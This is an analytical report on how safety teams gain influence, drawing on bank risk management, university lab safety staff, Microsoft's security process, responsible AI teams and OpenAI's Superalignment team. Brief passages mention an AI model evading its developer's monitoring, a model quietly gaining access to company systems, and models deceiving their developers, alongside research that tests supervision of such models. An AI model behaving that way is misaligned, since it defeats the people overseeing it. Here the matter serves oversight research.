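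Not everyone would call that a failure of purpose. Kaplan and Mikes argue in *Risk Management* that good risk management adds value by allowing firms to take on riskier projects and strategies. A bank's shareholders may want this, and they bear much of the loss if those projects or strategies fail. An AI safety team could also become popular by finding ways to release more dangerous models with better safeguards. That would sometimes be the right decision, but people outside the company would bear much of the remaining risk.

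### What a safety team could copy from Saxon

The quarterly review is the easiest practice to copy. For every model in training, a safety team could produce a one-page report with the model's scores on a few dangerous capabilities, the change since the last version and the threshold at which the company has agreed to add safeguards. The testers would present it themselves at the meeting where executives plan releases. Product engineers could help make the tests faster and easier to run, but the testers would have to keep control of the thresholds, as Saxon's risk managers kept control of their tools. Otherwise the thresholds could gradually shift to whatever is convenient, much as the university sustainability managers dropped tasks they expected others to dislike.

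Banks also faced outside pressure, one of two advantages that AI developers mostly lack. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* links the growth of risk management in banking to a long-held wish among regulators and market participants to control uncertainty. An executive at Saxon who ignored the risk department would probably have had to answer for it to a banking supervisor. AI developers' duties are much newer and leave them a lot of freedom over what their internal reports contain.

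The other advantage was data. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default within a year. If the defaults are independent, the total will typically differ from 200 by about 14, so 300 defaults would show that the model is wrong. Now suppose a safety team estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident per release, the true figure is 10%, and the company releases three models a year. There is a 73% chance that the first year will pass without an accident, and about a 20% chance that five years will pass without one to show that the team's estimate was too low.

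Banks had plentiful data, but their most sophisticated risk models still failed in the financial crisis, when defaults were strongly correlated. A tool's errors spread through a company along with its use. A safety team that gives every executive a score should therefore also report how the score could be wrong, even if this makes the report less persuasive.

### Two safety groups in the same laboratories

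Saxon's risk managers worked their way into senior people's meetings, but the safety specialists in Huising's *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) gained their influence mostly among junior people. Huising spent two years at a large research university in the eastern United States, which she calls Eastern. She conducted 61 interviews and, for the first four months, shadowed the specialists five days a week.

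Eastern had two groups of safety specialists. Health physicists, here called the radiation staff, were responsible for radioactive materials, and biosafety officers for pathogens, toxins and other biological materials. Both groups had a legal mandate, comparable degrees and professional certificates. Laboratories needed an internal license to work with either type of material, and the heads of the two groups chaired the committees that approved license applications. Seventy-one laboratories used both types, so Huising could compare how the same researchers treated two groups with nearly the same formal authority.

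The groups differed in which tasks they kept. The radiation staff did everything themselves, including collecting waste and delivering containers. The biosafety officers concentrated on licensing, training and annual inspections, and left the rest to contractors, the facilities department and the laboratories. Huising traces this difference to the preferences of the people who founded the groups in 1949 and 1977. Biosafety groups at other universities divide the work in other ways, so the material itself did not require this arrangement.

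| | Radiation staff | Biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in the laboratories | Two or three times a month, often unannounced | Once a year, for inspection and training |
| Waste and supplies | Collected and delivered by the staff themselves | Left to contractors and the laboratories |
| Spills and accidents | Handled by the staff themselves | Left to contractors |
| Complaints Huising recorded | 7 | 13 |
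| Complaints that reached managers | 0 | 11 |

For decades the difference had no visible consequences. Then the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected Eastern and found no major violations, but also no system that anyone could describe. The university agreed to build one and hired managers who were supposed to turn the specialists' knowledge into written procedures and move much of the oversight to the academic departments. The specialists in both groups quietly avoided writing anything down. Researchers' complaints gave the managers a reason to intervene, and all the complaints that reached them were about the biosafety officers.

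### How menial work produced compliance

Medical staff use the term scut work for routine, often dirty tasks that do not require a professional's training. Experts usually try to hand off such work because it takes time and makes them look less expert. Huising found that the radiation staff who kept it gained knowledge of the laboratories and the goodwill of the people in them.

The radiation staff learned how the laboratories worked by being there. One of them, who had spent 40 years at Eastern, said that laboratories have "a rhythm and a mood". He worried most when people looked tense, because they might be close to a discovery or a publication, and that was when they made mistakes. The biosafety officers read the laboratories' research plans, websites and journal articles. They knew the science well, but not what people did with a contaminated needle late in the evening. One officer gave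 a graduate student the wrong answer about how to dispose of a needle that was both radioactive and bloody, which was a common problem.

Waste collection could reveal undeclared laboratories. Contractors told a junior biosafety officer when they found waste containers outside a laboratory that had never produced such waste before, and he discovered several new users of pathogens this way. A senior colleague saw no need for this, since laboratories were required to register.

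The radiation staff earned goodwill by doing favors. At one meeting, administrators and professors spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire outside technicians to move their chemicals and biological materials to new rooms. A member of the radiation staff then explained in a few minutes how his own group would survey, pack and move the radioactive material, provided that the researchers stopped using it two days before the move. A professor thanked him afterwards and became much more welcoming to him in the laboratory. On another occasion, the most senior member of the group climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters, a job that had nothing to do with radiation.

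Frequent visits also let the radiation staff correct mistakes without embarrassing anyone. One staff member found a contaminated needle in the ordinary trash. The researcher said she had been told to do it that way and that the training was confusing. He listened as she repeated her complaint several times, told her to take the needles out of the bag and left her a proper container. His group retrained the laboratory within a week, and no manager heard about it.

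Huising calls the result relational authority, the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily. It resembles what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, but depends more on people's willingness to cooperate than on who has better information.

### What the biosafety officers lost

Both groups required laboratories to keep their doors closed, and researchers hated the rule. One complained that they would have to get up and close the doors about 40 times a day. The radiation staff heard the same complaint on every visit, agreed that the rule was a nuisance and asked researchers to close the doors anyway. Their sympathy was credible because they had to struggle through those doors with carts.

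The biosafety officers criticized open doors once a year and then left. Frustrated researchers complained to the department coordinators, who asked which regulation required the rule against open doors. None did, because the officers had based the rule on their professional judgment. The university changed the rule and replaced every sign. "This undercut our authority," one officer told Huising.

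The biosafety officers lost other tasks in the same way. Researchers did not understand the rules for biological sharps (needles, pipettes and broken glass), were reprimanded at the annual inspection and complained. Managers took responsibility for sharps away from the biosafety officers and offered it to the radiation staff, who accepted in exchange for more people and money. Managers also made the biosafety officers write down much of what they knew, which let the departments oversee a good part of the work without them.

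The officers had expertise, a legal mandate and control over licenses, and they were eager to get on with scientists. One was almost hit by a car as he rushed across a street to greet a famous professor. But they sought out professors and rarely met the students and technicians who handled the materials.

At an AI developer, comparable scut work might mean repairing the software that runs the tests, cleaning training data, answering alerts at night or helping an engineer add a filter before a deadline. People who do this work would learn which team is under pressure and which experimental model has quietly gained access to company systems. A policy specialist who reads the release documents would learn this later, if at all. The need for such work also affects hiring, because a team made up only of senior advisers cannot do much of it and may not want to.

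### The price of goodwill

The study measures compliance and complaints, and provides little information about accidents. Huising reports that before the new management system arrived, the university's records showed no difference in failures, accidents or problems between the two arrangements. The biosafety officers had less influence, but there is no evidence that this made anyone less safe.

The radiation staff's method also depended on discretion. One of them said that when you fix a problem yourself, there is no record and nobody outside the laboratory knows. This is a humane way to handle a misplaced needle, but it would be a bad mistake if an AI model had evaded its developer's monitoring. Other teams may be working with the same model, and executives or regulators can only recognize a pattern if someone has recorded each incident. A safety team could regularly do favors for engineers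 and still insist on a written report of every such incident, but it would lose some of their goodwill.

Safety staff who spend their days with a group also risk coming to see things its way. The radiation staff seem to have avoided this, as they kept the door rule while the biosafety officers lost theirs. But the hazards of the radioactive materials used in research had been well known for decades, and friendships could not change a Geiger counter's reading. Friendship can more easily influence a safety team's judgment about whether a strange test result is a warning or a fault in the test.

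Huising notes that complaints hurt the biosafety officers only because the new system collected them and brought them to people with the power to act. The researchers also ranked above the specialists, so help and patience achieved more than orders could. She suspects that expertise alone may be enough to make lower-ranking people comply. Researchers at AI developers are probably in a similar position to those at Eastern, since the people who build the models tend to have high standing and can complain directly to executives.

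Thibault Daudigeos's *In Their Profession's Service* (2013) examines workplace safety managers at a large construction company, who had little formal authority over the people running the work. They built networks of contacts and persuaded colleagues unobtrusively. This supports Huising's point about relationships, but it is weaker evidence about menial work, because Daudigeos did not compare his safety managers with a group that had delegated it.

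### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft's security staff eventually got a formal say over releases, whereas the risk managers and radiation staff did not gain their influence by stopping anything. The change at Microsoft followed a public embarrassment in 2001, when the worms Code Red and Nimda spread around the world through flaws in the company's web server software. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, the company's chairman and chief software architect, sent all employees a memo on what he called trustworthy computing. He told them to choose security when they had to choose between adding features and solving security problems.

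The Windows division acted on the memo within weeks. It stopped developing new features, and around 8,500 people took security training and then searched the existing code for flaws. The work took about two months, though the company had planned for about one. If everyone worked on it full time, that was more than 1,400 years of labor.

The halt is a rare example of a large company stopping work on its main product for safety's sake. Gates ordered it and could have ended it just as quickly; the security staff had neither the right nor the standing to order it. Their contribution was to be ready. Microsoft already had a central group that trained developers and reviewed code, so when thousands of engineers suddenly had to look for security flaws, someone could tell them how. A group founded on the day of the memo would have fallen into the opportunity trap because it would not have been ready.

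### From a single halt to a routine

A company cannot stop work for two months every time it worries about security, so Microsoft turned what it had learned into a standard process, the Security Development Lifecycle. From 2004, it required this process for products that faced the internet, served businesses or handled personal data. Steve Lipner, one of the managers responsible, described the process that year in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*.

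The process adds security work to every phase of development:

- The central security group assigns an adviser to the product while its developers are still planning it.
- During design, the developers write a threat model, a structured list of what an attacker might want and how he could get it.
- While they write the code, they use tools that scan it for known kinds of flaws.
- Before release, they spend a period only on reviewing code and testing security, a small version of the halt of 2002.
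- A team independent of the developers then conducts the Final Security Review.
- After release, security staff respond to reported flaws and feed what they learn back into the process.

In the final review, reviewers judge whether the product is secure enough to release to customers. Lipner placed this review two to six months before completion, early enough to act on the result. Reviewers do not try to find every remaining flaw, but if they see a pattern of similar ones, the developers must return to an earlier phase and fix the cause, such as a gap in training or a missing tool.

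Under Microsoft's later guide, *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (2010), if the adviser and the product team could not agree, the adviser could not approve the product and the team could not release it. The team then had to meet the requirements or ask senior executives to decide. On the ladder of authority, this is a right to sign off, with an appeal. Executives could still release the product, but they would know that the adviser had objected.

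Eastern's biosafety officers could also stop work from starting, since every laboratory needed a license, but this power did not protect them. Microsoft's reviewers had an advantage because developers had dealt with an adviser since the planning stage and knew months ahead what the review would require. Lipner also wanted the central group to be part of the development organization, because it needed frequent contact with designers and access to sensitive technical and business information. This arrangement brings reviewers close to the people they judge, which is why the independence of the final review matters.

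### Fewer security bulletins

To assess whether the process worked, Lipner counted Microsoft's security bulletins, which are public notices announcing flaws and their patches. He compared the number rated critical or important in the year after each version's release. Windows Server 2003, which had been through the halt and most of the new process, had fewer than half as many as Windows 2000, which had been through neither. Bulletins for Microsoft's database and email servers also became rarer after updates produced by similar security work.

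These figures come from a Microsoft manager whose program they made look good. Bulletins are also an imprecise measure of flaws, since one bulletin can cover several. Windows 2000 came out before Microsoft introduced severity ratings, so staff had to rate its bulletins in hindsight. Customers may have been slow to install the new version, which would have made it less interesting to attackers in its first year. But more people were looking for flaws in 2003 than in 2000, so the improvement could also have been larger than the count suggests.

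Even if the improvement was real, nobody can say how much of it came from the final review, because training, scanning tools and code reviews all changed at about the same time. Microsoft also shipped the new server with more features switched off, which removes opportunities for attack even if nobody finds a flaw. Another company that copied only the review would have no reason to expect the same result.

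The reviewers also missed flaws. In July 2003, less than three months after releasing Windows Server 2003, Microsoft had to patch a critical flaw in it and in older versions of Windows. In August the Blaster worm used this flaw to infect many unpatched computers.

### What would be harder for an AI developer

Security reviewers at Microsoft knew quite precisely what to look for, because programmers had been making the same kinds of mistake for years, and a tool could search millions of lines of code for them. Lipner could count the flaws that reviews missed only because outsiders kept checking the work and reporting them. Teams that build safeguards for AI models are in a similar position, because users soon publish tricks for getting around a filter. Teams that test for deception or for help with weapons have less to go on, because there is no agreed list of the ways a model might deceive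 its developer, and a flaw of this kind may never produce a public report.

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can patch it for every customer within hours, while Microsoft had to wait for millions of people to install an update. The developer loses this advantage completely if it publishes the model's weights. An update also cannot take back instructions that someone has already copied, or undo what a model did inside the company before release. The final review therefore has to catch more when the developer can repair less afterwards.

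Microsoft could also delay without losing many customers, because most of the world's personal computers ran Windows and few customers could switch to something else over a two-month wait. Many of them had suffered from the worms and wanted safer software, so the halt protected sales as well as users. An AI developer's customers can move to a competitor much more easily, and they may not notice, or pay for, a lower chance of a catastrophe that would mostly hit other people. A chief executive who stops a training run for two months is therefore asking shareholders to accept a cost they may never recover.

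## Responsible AI teams in technology companies

Responsible AI teams work on fairness, privacy, misuse and similar harms of a company's AI products. Technology companies began serious work on these harms around 2018, and researchers have since studied these teams far more than any other safety function inside AI companies. Most of the harms, such as a résumé filter that disadvantages women, are less drastic than those that worry a frontier developer's safety team, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen. But both kinds of team have to ask the people who build products for time, data and changes that bring in no revenue, and responsible AI teams usually do so without the right to stop a product.

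### Six years of studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, that questioned or observed people working in industry. The researchers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in several disciplines and followed citations until they found nothing new. The review includes 106 interview studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two controlled experiments.

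Some of the findings are encouraging. In the early studies, developers discovered bias in their models by accident or began testing for it after a casual conversation with colleagues. Since 2023, more developers have described routine fairness tests, specialized jobs and mandatory checklists, and some employers have made good documentation a performance target. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought attention to AI ethics had grown. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of a trend than comparing two different samples.

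Support from employers has improved much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Companies assign engineers and data scientists to model development first, while the designers and policy specialists on responsible AI teams have little job security. The people who remain take on work outside their formal roles, which the studies often cite as a cause of burnout.

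Responsible AI staff also usually have to fit their tests into the product team's timetable and budget, and many say they can only check for bias superficially. Senior managers often resist safeguards that would cost money or delay a launch.

Startups find it harder than large companies to support responsible AI work. Their staff may know that they should test a model for bias, but a company that could run out of money within a year has other priorities. Large companies can afford a dedicated team, though everyone else may then assume that the problem is being handled.

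The 120 studies don't represent 120 companies. Many researchers recruit through personal contacts in the same small field, so they may keep hearing about the same few employers. The reported progress could also partly reflect who is available for interviews. Once companies create official responsible AI jobs, researchers will meet more people with those jobs and established routines, even if little has changed elsewhere in the company. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they reviewed.

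The evidence on frontier developers is indirect because most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the speed and stakes of these companies' work may produce different problems.

### From volunteers to official roles

In late 2019, people often took on responsible AI work on their own initiative. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked on responsible AI by themselves, and 11 did it in addition to their official jobs. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

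Rakova and colleagues sorted what interviewees told them into common practices, emerging practices and hopes for the future. Most organizations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press. Some employees used this pressure in meetings by asking what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out about a problem. A few organizations had begun to set up internal review boards, responsible AI roles inside product groups, and ways to escalate concerns to management. Most interviewees hoped their company would eventually require a responsible AI review before releasing a new feature.

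The researchers then presented early results at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company with the common problems. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto AI systems that should not exist at all, and they wanted no other consideration to override the veto. This would be an unusually strong stop right on the ladder of authority. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, and they did not have to work out what a company would do if hundreds of employees could each end a project permanently.

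Much of what the interviewees hoped for in 2019 has since become more common. Deng and colleagues describe official roles, steering committees and risk checks that a product must pass before release. Veto power has spread much less. The studies in their review suggest that formal review boards remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Responsible AI staff are more likely to have a recognized mandate than in 2019, but there is little sign that their decision rights have grown as quickly.

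### Friendly colleagues and missing access

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and other events. Interviewees described the engineers and product managers they dealt with as largely agreeable rather than hostile, but said these colleagues then failed to carry out the recommendations.

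Ali and colleagues identify three obstacles for responsible AI staff in technology companies. The companies organized work and power around product launches, so requests that might delay a launch were likely to go unanswered. They rewarded measurable results, and harms that did not happen are hard to count. They also reorganized teams so often that responsible AI staff kept losing the contacts and product knowledge they depended on.

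The study calls these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they lacked the authority and resources to change their companies except by persuasion. Trying to do so also put them at personal risk, since an employee who objects to a product in a meeting can damage her career even if the company has published principles that support her. Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greatest for people from marginalized backgrounds, whose interests the field claims to protect.

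In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) describe in more detail how responsible AI teams work with product teams. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people at eight companies in the United States. Half of the interviewees worked at social media companies. One team could not test a product through the interface customers would use, so it wrote programs to scrape the results. Another team tried to track launch dates, but product teams sometimes kept them secret. A researcher who advised on a major launch remembered being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

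Some product teams made decisions about ethics without the responsible AI team. They believed they understood their platform best, or resented outsiders who told them what was right. The safeguards they built sometimes missed the cause of the problem, and the responsible AI team had to rebuild them. One company introduced a list of blocked words shortly before a public demonstration, and the list broke other systems.

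Even teams that got access had more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because a fix may remove a feature, while measurement doesn't interfere with a product team's goals. One team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people could misuse them. The product team set the terms of the compromise: it kept the feature, which it considered a selling point, and accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

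Many interviewees did not want the final say. They saw their role as providing information and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. This view is defensible when the harm is an occasional rude answer. The interviewees also resemble the university sustainability managers, who gave up tasks before anyone had objected.

It is hard to find cases in these accounts of responsible AI staff acting too early, which is the mistake the opportunity trap would predict. Product teams were more likely to involve them too late. Some responsible AI teams did build up their authority slowly, by trying new methods on less visible products or by introducing a release review as a voluntary service. One participant had to bang on "virtual doors" to get anyone to take part. By the time senior managers made the review compulsory, the team knew how to run it and the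 product teams knew what to expect.

### Product managers who leave it to others

Responsible AI staff often treat the product manager, who coordinates a product's engineers, designers and schedule, as the person they have to convince. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) sought product managers' own views. They interviewed 25 people in the United States who used generative AI at work or were building it into products, and surveyed 303 people in several countries who worked in or near product management.

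Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, did nothing about responsible AI because they assumed another team was handling it. One said a launch involved so many teams and so much bureaucracy that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool. Others saw themselves as carrying out rules set by higher management, and thought management should make the real decisions. A responsible AI specialist may therefore spend weeks persuading a product manager who thinks the specialist, or someone more senior, is already in charge of it.

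This assumption was convenient for the product managers because their companies promoted people for releasing products. One interviewee described what happens when someone blocks a release without explaining how to proceed: "I want to get promoted, but I can't because I can't ship this thing." In the survey, 77% said they or their teams struggled with a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, which one person can often do alone. Only 14% had carried out adversarial testing or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

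People who reported a company policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of also reporting such testing, which makes them less than 14 times as likely to report it. If 5% of people without a policy reported testing, for example, the figure for people with one would be just over 40%, or between eight and nine times as high. This is also only a correlation. A company that takes the danger seriously may both write a policy and pay for testers, in which case a policy alone would achieve little.

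The survey is weaker evidence about AI developers than about businesses in general. Fewer than half of the respondents said they were product managers, many worked in retail, manufacturing or other industries, and people could qualify just by using a chatbot at work. Google funded the study, and a large technology company circulated the call for interviews among its employees and partners.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studies a single organization that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI procedures. The researchers sat in on meetings of the governance and project teams, talked to developers and conducted five formal interviews. They had planned to improve the organization's tools, but decided that the developers' resistance and lack of engagement were the more pressing problem. Improving a questionnaire does not help much if developers think it doesn't apply to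 them.

### How teams get their requests accepted

Responsible AI staff can rarely order product teams to do anything, so they attach their requests to something those teams already have to do or want. The same few tactics appear in many of the studies, and each has drawbacks.

The most durable approach is to build the request into the launch process. At companies with more established teams, Ahlawat and colleagues found compulsory reviews alongside those for privacy, security and accessibility. The responsible AI team then doesn't have to find out which products exist, and product teams start thinking about possible harms earlier because they know someone will ask. But the review can become a form-filling exercise, and it may not give the team the right to withhold approval. The researcher who was told to do his or her best worked at a company with clear guidelines and release procedures.

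A second tactic is to express the concern as a number. One team added a fairness measure to the system its company used to compare versions of a product, so engineers saw the measure next to their business results without having to ask. A participant warned that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Numbers also direct attention to large groups of users. Suppose a product has 10 million users, 0.5% of whom write in a particular language, and a change harms 1% of this group. The change has harmed 500 people but raised the overall rate of harm by only 0.005 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

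Legal risk is the strongest argument these teams have. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. But a team that relies on this argument tends to end up working on what the law covers. One team was moved from explaining automated decisions to users to compliance work, and a member felt that it now served the company rather than the people who used its products. Another participant saw virtually no chance of a company adopting a fairness measure that hurt the product without legal risk in the near future. Safety teams at frontier developers can now cite the European and state laws on catastrophic risk, which responsible AI staff could not do in early 2023. But their work could narrow in the same way, leaving out dangers that these laws do not cover.

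Other teams rely on allies. They run workshops, assign a contact person to each product team or agree on shared performance targets. Like the radiation staff in the laboratories Huising studied, they hear about problems earlier if people know them. But allies are easiest to find among product managers who already care about the subject, so a team may help the most careful groups while the manager of the riskiest product ignores the team's messages. Building these relationships also takes time away from testing, and a reorganization can break up ties that took years to build.

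Finally, a team can ask for less. Some participants negotiated which problems a product team had to fix before launch and which could wait for later versions. Others proposed only fixes that could be added at the end of development, such as a filter, because it was too late to collect better training data. This gets some protection into the product, but it leaves the cause in place, and the postponed work has to compete with new features after launch. For many everyday harms, a company can correct its mistake in the next version. A safety team should be much more reluctant to compromise this way on a danger that could do irreversible damage, or on a model whose weights the company is about to publish.

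Public scandals can make all of these tactics temporarily unnecessary. During elections, unrest or bad press, companies gave responsible AI teams unusual freedom to change products. During one such period, an engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content and later turned it into a broader project. Teams can have proposals ready for these moments, as Microsoft's security staff did, but by then someone has usually been harmed.

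Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to release. The phrase fits because a team that keeps choosing requests it can win will eventually have a good record, but on only a few problems.

### What interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to find out how a request fails. A researcher who read only company policies would not learn that the testers had to scrape their own employer's product. Because people in different jobs and years made similar complaints, the complaints are unlikely to come only from a few bitter employees.

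They are much less suited to showing how often this happens. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, so at least five out of six did not take part. Some of them cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with a grievance may be keener to talk than those whose work is going well, but those in the worst conflicts may have signed agreements that prevent them from talking. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

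Most studies also include only one side's account of a dispute. A responsible AI specialist may remember a sensible request that a product manager ignored, while the manager remembers a vague warning that arrived the week before launch. The study of product managers helps, but its participants worked at different companies from most of the specialists in other studies, so nobody can compare their accounts of the same dispute. Such checks are almost impossible because researchers promise participants anonymity to protect them, which prevents readers from telling whether two studies describe the same company.

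Few studies can show whether the products became less harmful. Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study often admitted they did not know how product teams had reached their final decisions. A team's popularity and the number of arguments it won may be poor measures of how much harm it prevented. Longer observation inside companies would help, but few companies allow it.

Most evidence also comes from Western countries. Only nine of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review included participants from Asia. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or closely related work. They too found organizational resistance and inertia, and they found that some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red teaming experience, and many worked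 at universities or outside contractors rather than technology companies.

### Three teams in the news

In three cases, the companies' names and explanations are known. All three involve teams at large, profitable companies that had publicly committed to responsible AI.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI research team. In 2020, Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google was developing such models and already used one in its search engine. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions. In early December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru said Google had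 fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said Gebru had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticized its diversity efforts to colleagues. Members of her team replied that reviewers had often approved papers at short notice, and more than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company, and put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of its responsible AI work.

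The two sides disagree about the reasons but agree on who had the authority. The team's mandate was to study the harms of AI, but it could publish its findings only with permission from Google, which was investing heavily in the technology the team studied. Its members had expertise and a high reputation outside Google, but neither gave them a right of appeal within the company. Google continued work in the field under new leaders, and it moved its responsibility teams again in 2024 and 2026.

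Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but closed its Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply responsible AI principles to products. According to the newsletter Platformer, which reported the closure in March 2023, the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Microsoft then eliminated the rest as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

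Microsoft said that it remained committed to responsible AI and had over the years added staff for it in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Platformer also obtained a recording of the meeting about the earlier reorganization, in which an executive told the team that top management was pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and that more of the team's work would move into the product groups. Former members feared that this would leave nobody to show designers how to apply the rules.

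Both accounts could be true, since a company can employ more people on responsible AI overall and still lose the group that knew how to turn a principle into a design. Microsoft's timing is harder to defend. It reduced the team just as it was preparing to add a new and poorly understood technology to its search engine and office software, when experienced design advice would have been most useful. The office that survived had a formal role in the company's governance, while the team that disappeared had depended on product groups wanting its help.

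Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as the news site The Information first reported. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI, and that the staff would keep supporting this work across the company. Business Insider had reported that the team, founded in 2019, had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before carrying out its proposals. Job cuts earlier in the year had already weakened the team.

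There is a reasonable case for such a move, because people who sit with the product group learn about plans earlier, can fix problems themselves and no longer have to ask for access. If the old team spent most of its time negotiating, its members may have achieved more after the move. But their new managers' main task was to release generative AI products. An employee who thinks a launch should wait has to tell the person who decides on her promotion, and no longer has a separate team leader who could take the objection higher.

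## OpenAI's Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

Responsible AI teams mostly deal with products that are about to launch, but OpenAI also created three teams to prepare for AI systems that did not exist yet. None of them had the right to stop a launch, and OpenAI had dissolved all three by February 2026. Their names and tasks refer to two hypothetical stages of AI: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would be far smarter than any person.

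| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | May 2024, after ten months | October 2024 | February 2026, after about 16 months |
| Task | Find ways to control superintelligent AI | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Promote OpenAI's mission inside and outside the company |
| Led by | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Miles Brundage | Joshua Achiam |
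| Staff at the end | About 25 | Not public | Six or seven |
| Strongest known right | To request computing power | To advise executives and the board | None known |

### A goal with a deadline

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. OpenAI's main alignment method at the time relied on people to judge a model's answers, but people cannot reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike set the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. They would count the problem as solved only if they could also convince other machine learning and safety specialists that they had solved it.

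They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then to use vast amounts of computing power to let it work on the rest of the problem. Before they could trust such a system, they needed:

- a way to train it on tasks that people cannot easily check, partly by having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems
- automated searches for bad behavior, and for signs of it in the model's internal workings
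- a test of the whole procedure, in which researchers deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods detect them

The Superalignment team started with advantages that few new corporate functions have. Its task was public and fairly specific. Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board, had made the project his main research. Leike was already head of alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports a post in which he wrote that most of his previous team had joined the new one. Other groups remained responsible for the safety of current products, so Superalignment had little reason to quarrel with the product group over launches, but it competed with every other research group for computing power.

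### An experiment with a weak supervisor

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared in December 2023. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superintelligence, so Collin Burns and colleagues put a weak AI model in the position of the people. A model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, labeled a set of examples and made many mistakes. The much stronger GPT-4 then learned from those labels. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 could still close:

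(GPT-4 trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (GPT-4 trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scored 60%, and GPT-4 scored 90% when trained on correct labels and 80% when trained on the weak model's labels, GPT-4 would have closed two-thirds of the gap between 60% and 90%. In the actual experiments on language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance with a training method that encouraged it to keep its confident answers even when they conflicted with the labels. A strong model can apparently outperform the weak model that labels its training data.

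This was a good first result, but it had limits. GPT-4 closed much less of the gap when it had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how developers train their products. The experiment also did not test a model that tries to deceive its supervisor. The same month, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on similar problems.

### What 20% could mean

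OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Leike called this "not a small amount", but the wording left unclear how much compute OpenAI had promised.

The 20% pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which might include chips it had ordered but not yet received. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" when it reported the pledge, which made it sound as if it also covered future computing power.

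Nor was there a delivery schedule. A person familiar with the team's work later told Fortune magazine that nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth. Suppose the chips secured by July 2023 could deliver 100 units of computing power a year. The team would then receive:

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
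|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The first-year figures differ by a factor of ten. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, from 100 units to 800, the team would get only 2.5% of it in the fourth year, even under the most generous interpretation.

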